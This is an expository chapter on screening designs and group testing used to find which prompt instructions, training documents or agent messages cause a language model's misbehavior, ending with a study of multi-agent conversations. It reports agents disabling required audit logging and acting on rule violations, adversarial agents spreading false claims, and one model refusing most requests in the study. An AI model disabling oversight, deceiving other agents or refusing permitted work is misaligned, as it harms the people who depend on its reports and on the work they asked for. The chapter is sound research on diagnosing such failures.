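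Wu (2017) argues in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* that an investigator can sometimes separate aliased effects without any new runs. In a filtration experiment with defining relation I = ABCD, five effects stood out on a half-normal plot, including A and the interaction AD. Wu replaces A and AD with a single *conditional main effect*, the effect of A when D is on. Doing the same for D and DB reduces the five effects to three, which fit about as well and are easier to explain in engineering terms. The argument relies on simplicity, and AD still has the same column as BC, so a skeptic would want a few more runs to confirm the three-effect model.

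The twelve-run Plackett-Burman design is *nonregular*, meaning that no generator produces it and its aliasing is partial. Woods and Lewis explain that one third of every two-factor interaction is added to or subtracted from the estimated main effect of each of the nine other factors. In a 16-run regular design for eleven factors, each interaction distorts at most one main effect, but by its full size. In the earlier example of joint causes, the interaction between instructions 4 and 9 is 20 points, so instructions 5, 7 and 11 would each appear to raise the rate by 6.7 points, and the other six harmless instructions would each appear to lower it by the same amount.

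### Five changes to a small language model

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a resolution V design to train language models. The response was the error in predicting held-out text, known as the loss, so the experiment concerns performance and not misbehavior. It does show what these designs can deliver when every run is a training run. The five factors were published improvements to a model's design or training:

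- E: many small expert subnetworks, only a few of which are active for each word.
- M: the Muon method of updating the model's weights.
- H: a hybrid that replaces most of the attention layers, which relate each word to earlier ones, with a cheaper kind of memory.
- S: extra normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range.
- G: a gate on the output of the attention layers, paid for by making other layers narrower.

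Sengupta ran the 16 of the 32 combinations that satisfy I = GMSEH, which are those with one, three or five switches on. Sengupta trained each twice with different random seeds, which took as many trainings as running all 32 combinations once. Each model had about 51 million active parameters and trained on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).

Four of the five switches lowered the loss. The main effects were −0.098 for E, −0.051 for M, −0.037 for H and −0.019 for S, while G's effect of +0.002 was within the ±0.004 margin for noise. Estimates from the two seeds had a correlation of 0.996 across all 15 effects. Six of the ten two-factor interactions also exceeded the margin. The largest was 0.012, which by the definition above means that turning on one switch changed the benefit of the other by 0.024, more than the average benefit of S.

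Testing one factor at a time can overstate a factor's benefit. Adding the gate alone to the plain model lowered the loss by 0.019, about as much as the extra normalization did on average, but across the 16 combinations the gate had no average benefit. The experiment does not show which other switch made the gate redundant. It also does not show whether removing the gate from the full set of five would help, because that combination was not among the 16.

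The repeats also provided a check on Lenth's method. Applied to the first seed alone, the method gave a noise estimate of about 0.020 for a single run, almost six times the 0.0036 measured from the repeats, and only E, M and H stood out. Because so many of the effects were real, their spread was a poor guide to the noise. The repeats could not remove the aliasing. For example, the estimate for the interaction of G and M also contains the three-way interaction of S, E and H, so Sengupta can read it as a two-factor interaction only by assuming that the three-way one is small.

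### Sparsity, hierarchy and heredity

That assumption is called *effect hierarchy*: main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than interactions among three or more factors. Sengupta's results fit it, since the largest interaction is an eighth the size of the largest main effect. They fit sparsity badly, since four of the five factors were active, but Sengupta had chosen improvements that other researchers had already found to work, whereas someone screening a prompt for causes of misbehavior starts with a much less selective list.

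A third assumption, *effect heredity*, helps the investigator decide which interactions to look for. Under strong heredity, an interaction matters only if both of its factors have main effects, while weak heredity requires only one. Woods and Lewis report that hierarchy has substantial support from physical experiments and that strong heredity sometimes fails in industrial ones, but none of this evidence comes from language models.

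If only a few factors matter, the investigator can reanalyze the twelve runs using only those factors' columns. For instructions 4 and 9, each of the four combinations occurs in three runs. The average rates are 4% with neither instruction, 22% with instruction 4 alone, 14% with instruction 9 alone and 32% with both. Instruction 4 adds 18 points whether or not instruction 9 is present, so there is no sign of an interaction. If the behavior occurred only when both instructions were present, as with the joint causes in the earlier example, the four averages would be 0%, 0%, 0% and 40%.

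This works for any three factors as well. Box and Bisgaard show that for each of the 165 ways to pick three columns out of eleven, the twelve runs contain all eight combinations, with four of them repeated. Twelve runs cannot contain all 16 combinations of four factors. But Xu, Phoa and Wong report in *Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs* (2008) that an investigator can still estimate all four main effects and all six two-factor interactions if higher-order interactions are negligible. Regular designs of resolution III lack this property because some of their interactions are completely mixed with main effects.

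Xu and colleagues describe a procedure by Hamada and Wu that combines these ideas. The analyst selects the significant main effects, adds interactions that involve at least one of them, reconsiders all the main effects, and repeats until the model stops changing. In a twelve-run experiment on the fatigue life of repaired metal castings, the original analysis found a strong effect of factor F and a weaker one of factor D, whose sign contradicted earlier work. Together they explained 59% of the variation. The procedure replaced D with an interaction between F and G, which raised the figure to 89%. The estimate of D's effect had included a third of that interaction, which could explain the wrong sign. Factor G had no main effect worth including, so a search that required strong heredity would have missed the interaction.

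Twelve noisy runs may still give a poor estimate of an interaction's size. Gunter made up data for six factors in which factor X raised the response by 14 units when B was low and by 26 when B was high. Using a graphical analysis of the twelve results, Gunter correctly identified the interaction but estimated the two increases at about 8 and 25 units.

### Mirror-image runs and definitive screening

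With 24 runs, an investigator can keep two-factor interactions from distorting the main effects. The extra twelve runs repeat the first twelve with on and off swapped for every factor. Each interaction then distorts a main effect by equal and opposite amounts in the two halves, so the distortions cancel. In the example of joint causes, the false effects of 6.7 points would disappear.

*Definitive screening designs* rely on the same cancellation and generally need 2*d* + 1 runs for *d* factors, or 23 for eleven. They also give every factor a middle setting, which lets the investigator detect a response that rises and then falls. The middle setting is of little use for instructions, which are either in the prompt or not. It would be more useful for internal features, whose activity an investigator can halve.

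These designs do poorly when the response is far from a sum of simple effects. On the two test functions of Woods and Lewis, a 41-run definitive screening design flagged no inactive inputs, but it found only one of six active inputs in the first function and one of ten in the second.

### More candidates than runs

A *supersaturated* design has no more runs than factors, so main effects are aliased with one another as well as with interactions. One way to build such a design is to keep only the six runs of the twelve-run design in which instruction 11 is off (runs 1, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 12) and drop that instruction. Each of the other ten instructions is on in three of these six runs.

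With the invented results above, instruction 4 still has the largest apparent effect, 16.7 points. But the harmless instructions 2 and 5 come next, at 12.7 and 12.0, and instruction 9 appears to add only 4.7. Each instruction's estimated effect now includes a third of every other instruction's main effect.

The usual remedy is the *Lasso*, a regression method that favors explanations with few causes. It chooses the set of effects that minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the effects' sizes. The penalty shrinks every effect and sets the small ones to exactly zero. In the full twelve-run design, where the columns are balanced against each other, it moves each effect toward zero by the same amount. A shift of 4 points would leave 14 for instruction 4, 6 for instruction 9 and zero for the rest. The analyst can then refit the two nonzero effects without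 the penalty to undo the shrinkage.

In the six-run version, the Lasso fails to single out the two causes, instructions 4 and 9. As the penalty falls, instruction 4 enters the model first, followed by 2, 5 and then 9. Fitting every possible pair works better. Of the 45 pairs, instructions 4 and 9 fit the six results best, with a squared error of 18 against 90 for the next-best pair, and their fitted effects are 20.5 and 11.5 points. This search succeeds because it considers only models with exactly two causes whose effects add up.

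Woods and Lewis cite simulations in which supersaturated designs work well when few factors are active and their effects are large. Those simulations support using the Dantzig selector, a close relative of the Lasso, and Woods and Lewis used it in their own test of 20 inputs in 16 runs. On a function with six active inputs, it found three of them and wrongly flagged two of the 14 inactive ones. On a function with ten active inputs, it flagged a larger share of the inactive inputs (nine of ten) than of the active ones (six of ten). Half of that function's inputs were active, so it was not sparse, and it also contained many interactions.

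Most supersaturated screens use a single batch of runs. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) proposes an adaptive design that eliminates factors over several rounds, so that later runs can focus on the factors that remain.

### Screening in groups

When there are thousands of candidates, the investigator can treat whole groups of them as factors. If 1,000 training documents are split into eleven groups of about 91, the twelve-run design can estimate the effect of every group by training the model twelve times. A second experiment then examines the members of the groups that matter. This is Dorfman's two-stage scheme, except that each test produces a measurement instead of a yes or no.

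*Sequential bifurcation* is the adaptive version. The investigator trains one model without any of the documents and another with all 1,000. If the second behaves worse, the investigator trains a third with only the first 512. The rise in bad outputs from none to 512 measures the combined effect of those documents, and the further rise from 512 to 1,000 measures the effect of the other 488, so one extra run measures both groups. The investigator keeps splitting every group whose effect exceeds a threshold. Each new run includes all the documents up to some point in the list, and the difference between runs with neighboring cutoffs gives the effect of the documents in between. With three causes among 1,000 documents, this takes at most 29 runs, the same maximum as Hwang's method, and it also estimates how much each cause contributes.

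Testing factors in groups works only if their effects add up and all have the same known sign. If a document that raises the rate by 10 points shares a group with one that lowers it by 10, the group appears harmless and the investigator discards both. Engineers often know which setting of a machine should increase the output and can call that setting "on". The investigator can do the same for some prompt instructions. "Say when you are unsure" probably makes the assistant more cautious, so the investigator could count its absence as "on". With training documents, the investigator may not know in advance which ones raise the rate and which lower it.

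Additivity fails if any one cause can raise the rate to its maximum. The rate then stops rising at the first cause in the list, so later causes go unnoticed. To check for two-factor interactions, Woods and Lewis suggest adding the mirror image of each run and repeating the analysis. If the two analyses select different candidates, interactions are probably present.

The investigator can also reduce the risk of cancellation by assigning candidates to groups at random several times, swapping the meaning of on and off for some candidates. The investigator then keeps only the candidates that repeatedly fall into groups with large effects. Woods and Lewis report that this worked in simulations with thousands of factors, as long as very few were active. It takes more runs than the other group methods.

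## What if causes act only together, or can replace one another?

Group testing as described so far assumes that any one cause is enough to produce the misbehavior, and a Plackett-Burman design works best when effects add. Both assumptions can fail. The table shows when the misbehavior appears under five patterns involving up to three candidates, A, B and C.

| Switched on | Single: A | Joint: A and B | Redundant: A or B | Mixed: A with B or C | Inhibited: A unless B |
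|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | No | No |
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | No | No | No | No |
| A, B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A, C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, C | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Adding candidates one at a time tests only the rows with A, B or C alone, so it misses joint causes. Removing them one at a time tests the three rows with two candidates on, so it misses redundant causes. In the mixed pattern, no single addition starts the behavior, and single removals find A but not B or C, because B and C can replace each other.

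Under inhibition, the model behaves well with the full set and starts to misbehave when B is removed. For the office assistant, "Say when you are unsure" might be an inhibitor. Instruction 4 would do no harm while that line was in the prompt, but deleting it would lead the assistant to send unapproved emails.

### Joint causes and removal tests

Adding 667 of 1,000 training documents to a clean baseline gives the same training set as removing the other 333 from the full set. Addition and removal tests therefore differ only in how the investigator interprets the result. When the misbehavior needs all of its causes, removal tests follow the rule of ordinary group testing, so the same methods apply. For example, Hwang's method finds two causes that act only together among 1,000 documents in at most 20 removal tests.

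Inclusion pools designed for single causes can miss a pair of causes that act only together. None of the six pools in the earlier example contains both instruction 4 and instruction 9. If the assistant misbehaves only when both are present, all six pools test negative and COMP rules out all eleven instructions. The investigator would notice the mistake only by also running the full prompt, which triggers the misbehavior.

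Redundant causes act as ordinary causes in an inclusion test, but a removal test stops the behavior only if its pool contains all of them. Mixed causes, such as A together with either B or C, are not ordinary in either kind of test. A removal test stops the behavior only if its pool contains either A or both B and C.

### How often do both causes appear in the same run?

If each candidate is on with probability *p*, independently of the others, two causes that act only together are both on in a fraction *p*² of runs. That is one run in 4 at *p* = 1/2, one in 16 at *p* = 1/4 and one in 10,000 at *p* = 1%. If three causes must act together, all three are on in one run in a million at *p* = 1%.

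The main effects shrink too. If a joint pair produces the behavior in 40% of conversations, each member's main effect is 40 points times the chance that the other is on. That is 20 points at *p* = 1/2 but 0.4 points at *p* = 1%, which is far too small to detect in runs of 100 conversations.

Large pools solve this problem if only one pair of documents acts jointly. With two-thirds of the 1,000 documents on in each run, both causes are on in 4/9 of the runs. Each time the misbehavior appears, the investigator can clear every document that was off. A given innocent document is off while both causes are on in 4/27 of the runs, or 14.8%, so 62 runs have at least a 95% chance of clearing all 998 innocent documents. This method fails if there are several separate pairs, because a document in one pair can be off while another pair produces the misbehavior.

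### Interactions in the twelve-run design

The twelve-run Plackett-Burman design turns each factor on in half of the runs, so any two factors are often on together. The next table gives the effects for two candidate causes, assuming the misbehavior appears in 40% of conversations where the pattern allows it.

| Pattern | Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Interaction of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
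| Joint | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Redundant | +20 | +20 | −20 |
| Inhibited | +20 | −20 | −20 |

Joint and redundant causes differ only in the sign of their interaction. In the mixed pattern, A has a main effect of 30 points, while B and C have main effects of only 10 points each, which noise can easily hide.

When the design holds eleven factors, it has no column left for that interaction, and one third of the interaction leaks into each of the other nine main effects, as described above. For example, if instructions 4 and 9 are joint causes, instruction 5 appears to do harm because it is on in two of the three runs where both are on (runs 4, 6 and 11).

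Adding the twelve mirror-image runs, which statisticians call *foldover*, removes this false effect because six of the resulting 24 runs contain the pair, and instruction 5 is on in three of those and off in three.

Foldover does not remove the leakage from three-factor interactions. If the emails also require instruction 2, all three causes are on in three of the 24 runs. Each cause then has a main effect of 10 points, and each of the eight harmless instructions still appears to add or subtract 3.3 points.

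A resolution V design would also avoid this leakage, but it would need 128 runs. An investigator who already suspects instructions 4 and 9 can instead turn the other nine off and do four runs, with neither instruction, only 4, only 9, and both. In that order, joint causes would give rates of 0%, 0%, 0% and 40%, and redundant causes would give 0%, 40%, 40% and 40%.

### Complexes

In *complex* group testing, a pool is positive only if it contains every member of at least one set of causes, and the investigator has to find all the sets. Pham and Ta (2026) point out in *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* that this is the same problem as learning a hidden network whose links can join more than two points. Complex group testing covers every pattern in the first table except inhibition.

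Under the counting bound, finding one joint pair among 1,000 documents takes at least 19 tests, because there are 499,500 possible pairs. Finding three pairs takes at least 55, compared with 28 for three single causes. *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) describes an adaptive method that comes close to this minimum when there are many documents and only a few small sets of joint causes. It needs about *sℓ* log₂ *n* tests to find *s* sets of up to *ℓ* members each among *n* documents, or about 60 for three pairs among 1,000.

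With many sets, the number of tests needed can grow much faster. To see one set's effect alone, the investigator must switch off at least one member of every other set, and each added set multiplies the number of ways to do that. Pham and Ta cite a lower bound on the order of (2*m*/*r*)^(*r*/2) tests for *m* sets of up to *r* members. For 30 sets of six, the bound is on the order of 1,000 tests, however few candidates there are.

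Fixed designs that are guaranteed to work also need many more tests when causes act jointly. In one construction that Pham and Ta describe, the number of tests is proportional to log *n* times a factor of about 38 for three single causes, 145 for three joint pairs and 384 for three joint triples.

Pham and Ta study joint triples that occur at random. The number of tests then needs to grow only in proportion to the number of triples times log *n*, even in a fixed design. Decoding is harder, because a version of COMP would have to check every possible triple, and 1,000 candidates form 166 million of them. Their decoder starts with large blocks of candidates. It discards any combination of three blocks that appeared together in a negative test, splits each block in the remaining combinations into three, and repeats until the blocks are single candidates.

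An investigator who knows more about the pattern can use fewer tests. *Concomitant group testing* applies when a pool is positive if it contains at least one member of each of several separate groups, such as {A} and {B, C} in the mixed pattern. According to *Concomitant Group Testing* (2023), treating such a problem as one of general complexes takes considerably more tests.

### Thresholds

In *threshold* group testing, a pool is positive if it contains at least *t* causes, whichever they are. In the earlier example, where any two of three instructions are enough, *t* is 2. Van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden (2026) note in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* that an investigator who already knows *t* − 1 of the causes (one cause, when *t* is 2) can put them in every pool, so that any one of the remaining causes makes a pool positive.

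Without a known cause, the pools should be larger. In large problems with rare causes, the best average number of causes per pool is 1.68 for a threshold of two, compared with 0.69 in ordinary group testing. With 30 causes among 1,000 candidates, each pool should therefore hold about 56 candidates instead of 23.

A higher threshold need not increase the number of tests. van der Hofstad and colleagues studied random fixed designs in which every candidate joins the same number of pools. These designs need as many tests as ordinary group testing when causes are very rare, and fewer when causes are somewhat more common. The proof is complete for a threshold of two, but for higher thresholds it relies on an unproved conjecture. If causes make up a constant share of the candidates, the evidence suggests that a threshold makes the problem harder.

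Fast decoding requires more tests, though. In *Efficient designs for threshold group testing without gap* (Bui, Chee and Vu, 2024), the number of tests for a threshold of two grows with the cube of the number of causes, apart from logarithmic factors. Van der Hofstad and colleagues cite an earlier result in which it grows with the square, but that result does not address decoding time.

### Inhibitors

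An inhibitor makes a pool negative even if a cause is present, so a negative pool no longer reliably clears its members. Suppose instructions 4 and 9 are each enough to cause unapproved emails, but instruction 10 blocks both. In the six-pool example, pools D and F would then turn negative, and COMP would rule out all eleven instructions. Pools C and E would still be positive, and the investigator could tell from this contradiction that the simple model is wrong.

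The investigator has to identify the inhibitors as well as the causes. *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (2014) gives a lower bound on the number of tests, based on the number of ways to choose both. For three causes among 1,000 candidates, one inhibitor raises this bound from 28 tests to 38, and three raise it to 55. The paper's fixed design uses more tests than the bound, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the ratio of inhibitors to causes.

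If an inhibitor blocks only some of the causes, the investigator may also want to know which ones it blocks. That brings the minimum for three causes and three inhibitors to 64 tests. *Learning Immune-Defectives Graph through Group Tests* (2015) identifies the worst case as all the inhibitors blocking the same cause, because the investigator can then detect them only through that cause.

### Writing the response as a sum

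Another approach handles all these patterns together. It writes the response as a sum of contributions from sets of candidates and looks for the few sets that matter. Let *f*(*S*) be the response when the candidates in set *S* are on. Its *Möbius coefficients* *M*(*T*) are defined by

*f*(*S*) = Σ *M*(*T*), summed over all sets *T* contained in *S*.

A set therefore contributes only when all its members are on. To calculate a coefficient, the investigator uses the reverse formula:

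*M*(*T*) = Σ (−1)^(|*T*| − |*S*|) *f*(*S*), summed over all sets *S* contained in *T*.

A pair's coefficient is the response with both causes on, minus the response with each one on alone, plus the response with neither on. Suppose the misbehavior occurs at a rate of 40% when triggered and never otherwise. A joint pair then has a single nonzero coefficient, +40 for the pair. A redundant pair has three: +40 for each member and −40 for the pair, which corrects the double counting. If B inhibits A, the coefficients are +40 for A and −40 for AB. In the mixed pattern, where A needs either B or C, they are +40 for AB, +40 for AC and −40 for ABC.

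Heavy redundancy is not sparse in this form. Ten copies of a document, each enough alone, produce 1,023 nonzero coefficients.

The *Fourier coefficients* *F*(*T*) use every possible setting of all *n* candidates:

*F*(*T*) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| *f*(*S*), summed over all sets *S*.

The sign depends on whether an odd or even number of members of *T* are on. The Fourier coefficients are the effects of a factorial design in another notation. A candidate's main effect is −2 times its Fourier coefficient, and a two-factor interaction is twice the coefficient of the pair. A pair that acts only together and produces the misbehavior 40% of the time has four Fourier coefficients, each 10 points in size: one for the pair, one for each member and one for the empty set.

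### Finding the nonzero coefficients

Calculating every coefficient takes 2ⁿ runs. Kang and colleagues showed that far fewer are enough if only *K* Möbius coefficients are nonzero and none involves more than *t* candidates. In a small example, suppose the assistant sends unapproved emails 30 points more often when instructions 4 and 9 are both on, and 10 points more often when instruction 7 is on. The algorithm has four steps:

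1. **Switch pools on and off.** The investigator picks *b* pools, which may overlap, and tries all 2ᵇ ways of switching them. A candidate is on only if every pool that contains it is on. Let pool P contain the odd-numbered instructions and pool Q instructions 1 to 5. The rate is 40% with both pools on, 10% with only P on, and zero with only Q on or neither.
2. **Calculate the coefficients of the pools.** They are 40 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 30 for P and Q together, 10 for P and zero for Q. Each is the sum of all interactions that have members in exactly those pools. The pair 4 and 9 has a member in each pool, while instruction 7 is only in P. Interactions that contribute to the same sum are aliased.
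3. **Identify the members.** The investigator repeats these runs with an extra pool switched off throughout. If a coefficient comes from one interaction, it drops to zero when the extra pool contains any of its members and otherwise stays the same. Each extra pool is thus an ordinary group test for the members of the interaction. Any other change shows that several interactions are mixed together.
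4. **Peel.** The investigator does all this with three different choices of the original pools. An interaction that is alone in one set of results may be mixed with another in the next. After identifying it, the investigator subtracts it everywhere, which can leave another interaction alone and ready to identify. The process repeats until nothing remains to subtract.

About *K* sums per choice of pools are enough to separate most of the interactions, and identifying their members takes on the order of *t* log *n* extra pools, so the total number of runs grows as *Kt* log *n*. Kang and colleagues prove that if the interactions are scattered at random, this works in large problems, with a chance of error that shrinks as 1/*K*. They acknowledge that real interactions can cluster. For example, words that interact strongly in pairs are likely to appear together in important triples.

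In noiseless simulations with no limit on interaction size, they recovered 100 interactions among 1,000 inputs by testing roughly 100,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. They also proved that a version of the algorithm tolerates random noise under certain conditions.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Noise was a more serious problem with real models. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that the Möbius algorithm fails in practice because its coefficients amplify small errors. The coefficient of a triple adds and subtracts eight results, so its noise variance is eight times that of one result. A Fourier coefficient averages over its runs, which reduces the noise.

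SPEX follows the same plan with Fourier coefficients. To identify the members of an interaction, it repeats the runs with a chosen set of inputs flipped between on and off. The coefficient keeps its size, but its sign reverses if the flipped set contains an odd number of the interaction's members. The flipped sets come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can still identify the members when noise makes some signs wrong. With the settings in the paper, SPEX makes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ *n* model calls for *n* inputs, or about 38,000 for 1,000 inputs.

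The main SPEX experiments used ordinary language tasks, not unsafe behavior. The inputs were words in film reviews, and words or sentences in passages that a model used to answer questions. The experiments measured accuracy by *faithfulness*, the share of the variation in the model's output that the fitted sum explains when random inputs are masked. On long inputs, SPEX was up to about 20% more faithful than methods that score each input separately. In one passage of 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction SPEX found was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

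A wrong answer to a moral puzzle comes closer to misbehavior. In a changed version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley". This is consistent with the model answering the familiar version, though one example cannot establish this.

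*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX for the same faithfulness. SPEX needs roughly 20,000 calls for 100 inputs. ProxySPEX masks inputs at random and trains boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the model's output. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients without calling the model again and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the two tasks where the researchers checked. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the Lasso without interactions.

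The trees need so few examples because the largest interactions tend to be hierarchical. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, Butler and colleagues removed one member at a time from each important interaction. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the important ones. This resembles the effect heredity that statisticians assume in factorial experiments, but it does not show that the members have any effect alone. If two causes act only together, the Fourier coefficients for the pair and for each member are equally large, so the pair counts as perfectly hierarchical. The trees did poorly in simulations with ten large Fourier interactions and no smaller ones.

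Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to training data, using results from 300,000 earlier trainings of an image classifier, each on a random half of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The response was the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one, a stand-in for misbehavior. For 60 test images, ProxySPEX identified pairs of near-duplicate training images that were partly redundant, and sets of images that helped more together than separately. Butler and colleagues show examples of these images but do not report retraining the classifier without them. No one could afford to train a large language model anywhere near 300,000 times.

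### Collective Dependence Analysis

Direct evidence on unsafe behavior comes from conversations among AI agents. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) studies agents that break a rule because of messages that may each look harmless. In one task, an agent turns off audit logging that the rules require to stay on. Collective Dependence Analysis (CDA) treats the messages as candidate causes and looks for the smallest set whose removal stops the violation.

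The response is the log-odds that the model gives to the forbidden action over the permitted one, with values outside a range of 0 to 4 bits cut off. CDA combines inclusion and removal tests:

1. It removes each message alone from the full conversation, and also tries each message with all the others absent. The drop in the first case is the message's *necessity*, and the rise in the second is its *sufficiency*.
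2. Starting with no messages, it puts them back one at a time, except those whose return would revive support for the action. The messages left out form a set whose removal works.
3. Starting again with no messages, it adds the most influential until at least 70% of the support has returned, then drops any it does not need.
4. It draws up a shortlist of at most eight messages from these results and tests every combination of them, up to 256.

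Step 2 returns all the copies of a redundant message but may return only one member of a joint set. Step 3 does the opposite, so each step finds causes that the other may miss. For *N* messages, the total is at most 6*N* + 258 model evaluations. The average was 39 for conversations of 10 messages and 206 for conversations of 50.

Chidichimo built 2,520 harmful conversations with planted messages in single, joint, redundant, mixed and relayed arrangements. In 1,670 of them, the model favored the forbidden action and the messages increased its support for it. The deciding agent, Llama 3.3 70B, then faced the same decision again after different removals:

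| Messages removed | Violations |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Random messages, as many as CDA removed | 88% |
| The one with the highest necessity | 45% |
| Those ranked highest by Shapley sampling | 21% |
| Those ranked highest by necessity or sufficiency, as many as CDA removed | 13% |
| CDA's selection | 6% |
| Those chosen by GPT-6 Astra | 3% to 4% |

Shapley sampling estimates each message's average contribution over many random combinations. Here it used the same number of model evaluations as CDA. These averages can rank messages well without showing which ones an investigator must remove together.

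CDA outperformed single removals most when messages were redundant. In conversations with a redundant pair, violations fell from 99% to 7% after CDA's removals, but only to 81% after the best single removal. With three interchangeable messages, the violation rate was 10% after CDA's removals and 99% after the best single removal.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, did better than CDA just by reading the transcripts, naming exactly the planted messages in 2,516 of the 2,520 conversations. The comparison was closer on conversations the agents wrote themselves. CDA removed 2.7 messages on average and left a 9% violation rate. Astra matched that rate but removed 5.4 messages. When Chidichimo asked it for the smallest effective removal, it chose 2.8 messages and left a 16% rate. Agents made the correct deployment decision 89% of the time after Astra's larger removals, against 79% for CDA. Anthropic's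 Claude Fable 5.1 refused at least 85% of these requests. An investigator could reasonably use a model that reads transcripts to suggest suspects, then check them with removal tests.

CDA was weak at identifying three messages that cause a violation only together. Of the conversations with three such messages, 83% did not qualify for analysis, usually because the messages did not reliably produce the violation. In the two tasks that Chidichimo used to set CDA's thresholds, CDA identified exactly the right three messages in 68% of qualifying cases. In the other two tasks, only four cases qualified, and CDA succeeded in none. Shapley sampling also did poorly in the first two tasks, with a success rate of 28%, even though it was given the number of messages to find. Stopping a joint violation is easier than identifying all its causes, since removing any one of the three messages is enough to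 stop it.

Redundancy was the most common pattern in the conversations that agents wrote themselves. Of 485 qualifying violations, 61% had redundant causes, 17% mixed, 17% single and 5% joint. In the redundant cases, removing the most necessary message left 93% of decisions in violation. All of these violations came from one model in one simulated task, so the shares may differ elsewhere. Redundancy was also common in a separate experiment with agents scheduling meetings, though adversarial agents in that experiment were deliberately spreading a false claim. The support for the claim was redundant in 188 of the 220 cases where an agent had believed it. Removing the best single message reduced false answers from 58% to 50%. CDA's removals reduced them to 2%, but took out about half of the messages.

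CDA worked less well in longer conversations. With 200 messages, it reduced violations only from 47% to 21%, partly because it no longer removed every copy of a redundant message. Its removals can also prevent correct decisions. In games of Among Us, where players try to vote out hidden impostors, CDA's removals reduced correct votes against an impostor from 92% to 54%.

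## How many model queries does a noisy screen need?

Most of the run counts given so far assume that each run gives the right answer. Experiments on language models have at least five sources of error, and each needs a different remedy:

| Source of error | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of outputs | The assistant sends an unapproved email in one conversation but not in the next, with the same prompt | More conversations |
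| Choice of scenarios | Few of the test tasks give the assistant a reason to send email | More scenarios |
| Judge errors | The model that labels the conversations mistakes a draft for a sent email | A better judge, or checks by people |
| Training seeds | Two trainings on the same documents produce models that behave differently | More trainings |
| Dilution | A bad document has less influence among 500 others than among five | Smaller pools |

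*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first two prediction noise and data noise, and notes that repeating a fixed set of questions reduces only prediction noise. Using the same scenarios in every run helps because differences between scenarios then largely cancel out when the runs are compared.

### 3,400 conversations or 560?

Suppose the office assistant sends unapproved emails in 1% of conversations, and one of its eleven instructions raises this to 5%. To compare two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the investigator needs about

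*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

conversations in each group. Here that is 7.85 × 0.0574 / 0.0016, or 282.

Testing the eleven instructions one at a time takes twelve groups of 282 conversations, one for each instruction and one for the baseline, or about 3,400 conversations in total. The twelve-run Plackett-Burman design uses every conversation to test every instruction. Each instruction is on in 282 conversations and off in the other 282, so the design needs only about 560 in total, or 47 per run.

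The figure of 560 assumes independent conversations, additive effects, and only one cause. A second cause that also adds 4 points would raise the average rates to 3% and 7%, and the extra randomness would increase the total to about 920 conversations. If two instructions caused the behavior only when both were present, each would have a main effect of 2 points, and detecting it would take about 1,500 conversations.

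Both plans also test eleven instructions at once. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the ten harmless instructions is about 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by eleven, which raises the totals to about 970 and 5,800 queries.

### Errors by the judge

Investigators often use another language model to label the outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the rate that such a judge reports when the true rate is θ:

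*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Here *q*₁ is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, and *q*₀ is the share of good outputs that it passes. With *q*₁ = 90% and *q*₀ = 97%, true rates of 1% and 5% appear as 3.9% and 7.4%. More conversations make the estimates of these apparent rates more precise but do not correct them. The judge's errors also shrink the gap between the two rates from 4 percentage points to 3.5, and the false alarms add noise, so the balanced design needs about 1,370 conversations instead of 560.

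*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the reported rate by estimating *q*₁ and *q*₀ from outputs that people have also labeled. For rare behavior, it may be easier to have a person check every output the judge flags. This removes the false alarms, so the design needs about 630 conversations, and the person would read about 35 of them.

A screen is most at risk of a wrong result when an instruction changes the judge's error rate. If "Close with a list of next steps" made the judge mistake planned emails for sent ones, raising its false alarms from 3% to 6%, the instruction would appear harmful. Repeating the queries would not correct this, so the investigator should check the judge separately with each suspected instruction on and off.

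### New runs or more repeats?

With a prompt, trying a new setting takes no more work than repeating an old one, so the investigator could give each of the 560 conversations its own random set of instructions. The estimates of the main effects would be about as precise as with twelve settings, and the extra settings would help separate the main effects from the interactions that the twelve-run design mixes with them.

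When the candidate causes are training documents, each setting requires training a new model, and the random seed affects the result. Suppose the misbehavior rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around an average of 5%. Testing one model in 100 conversations then gives a total standard error of 3.7 points. Using 1,000 conversations reduces the error only to 3.1 points. Training a second model, testing each in 100 conversations and averaging the two rates reduces it to 2.6.

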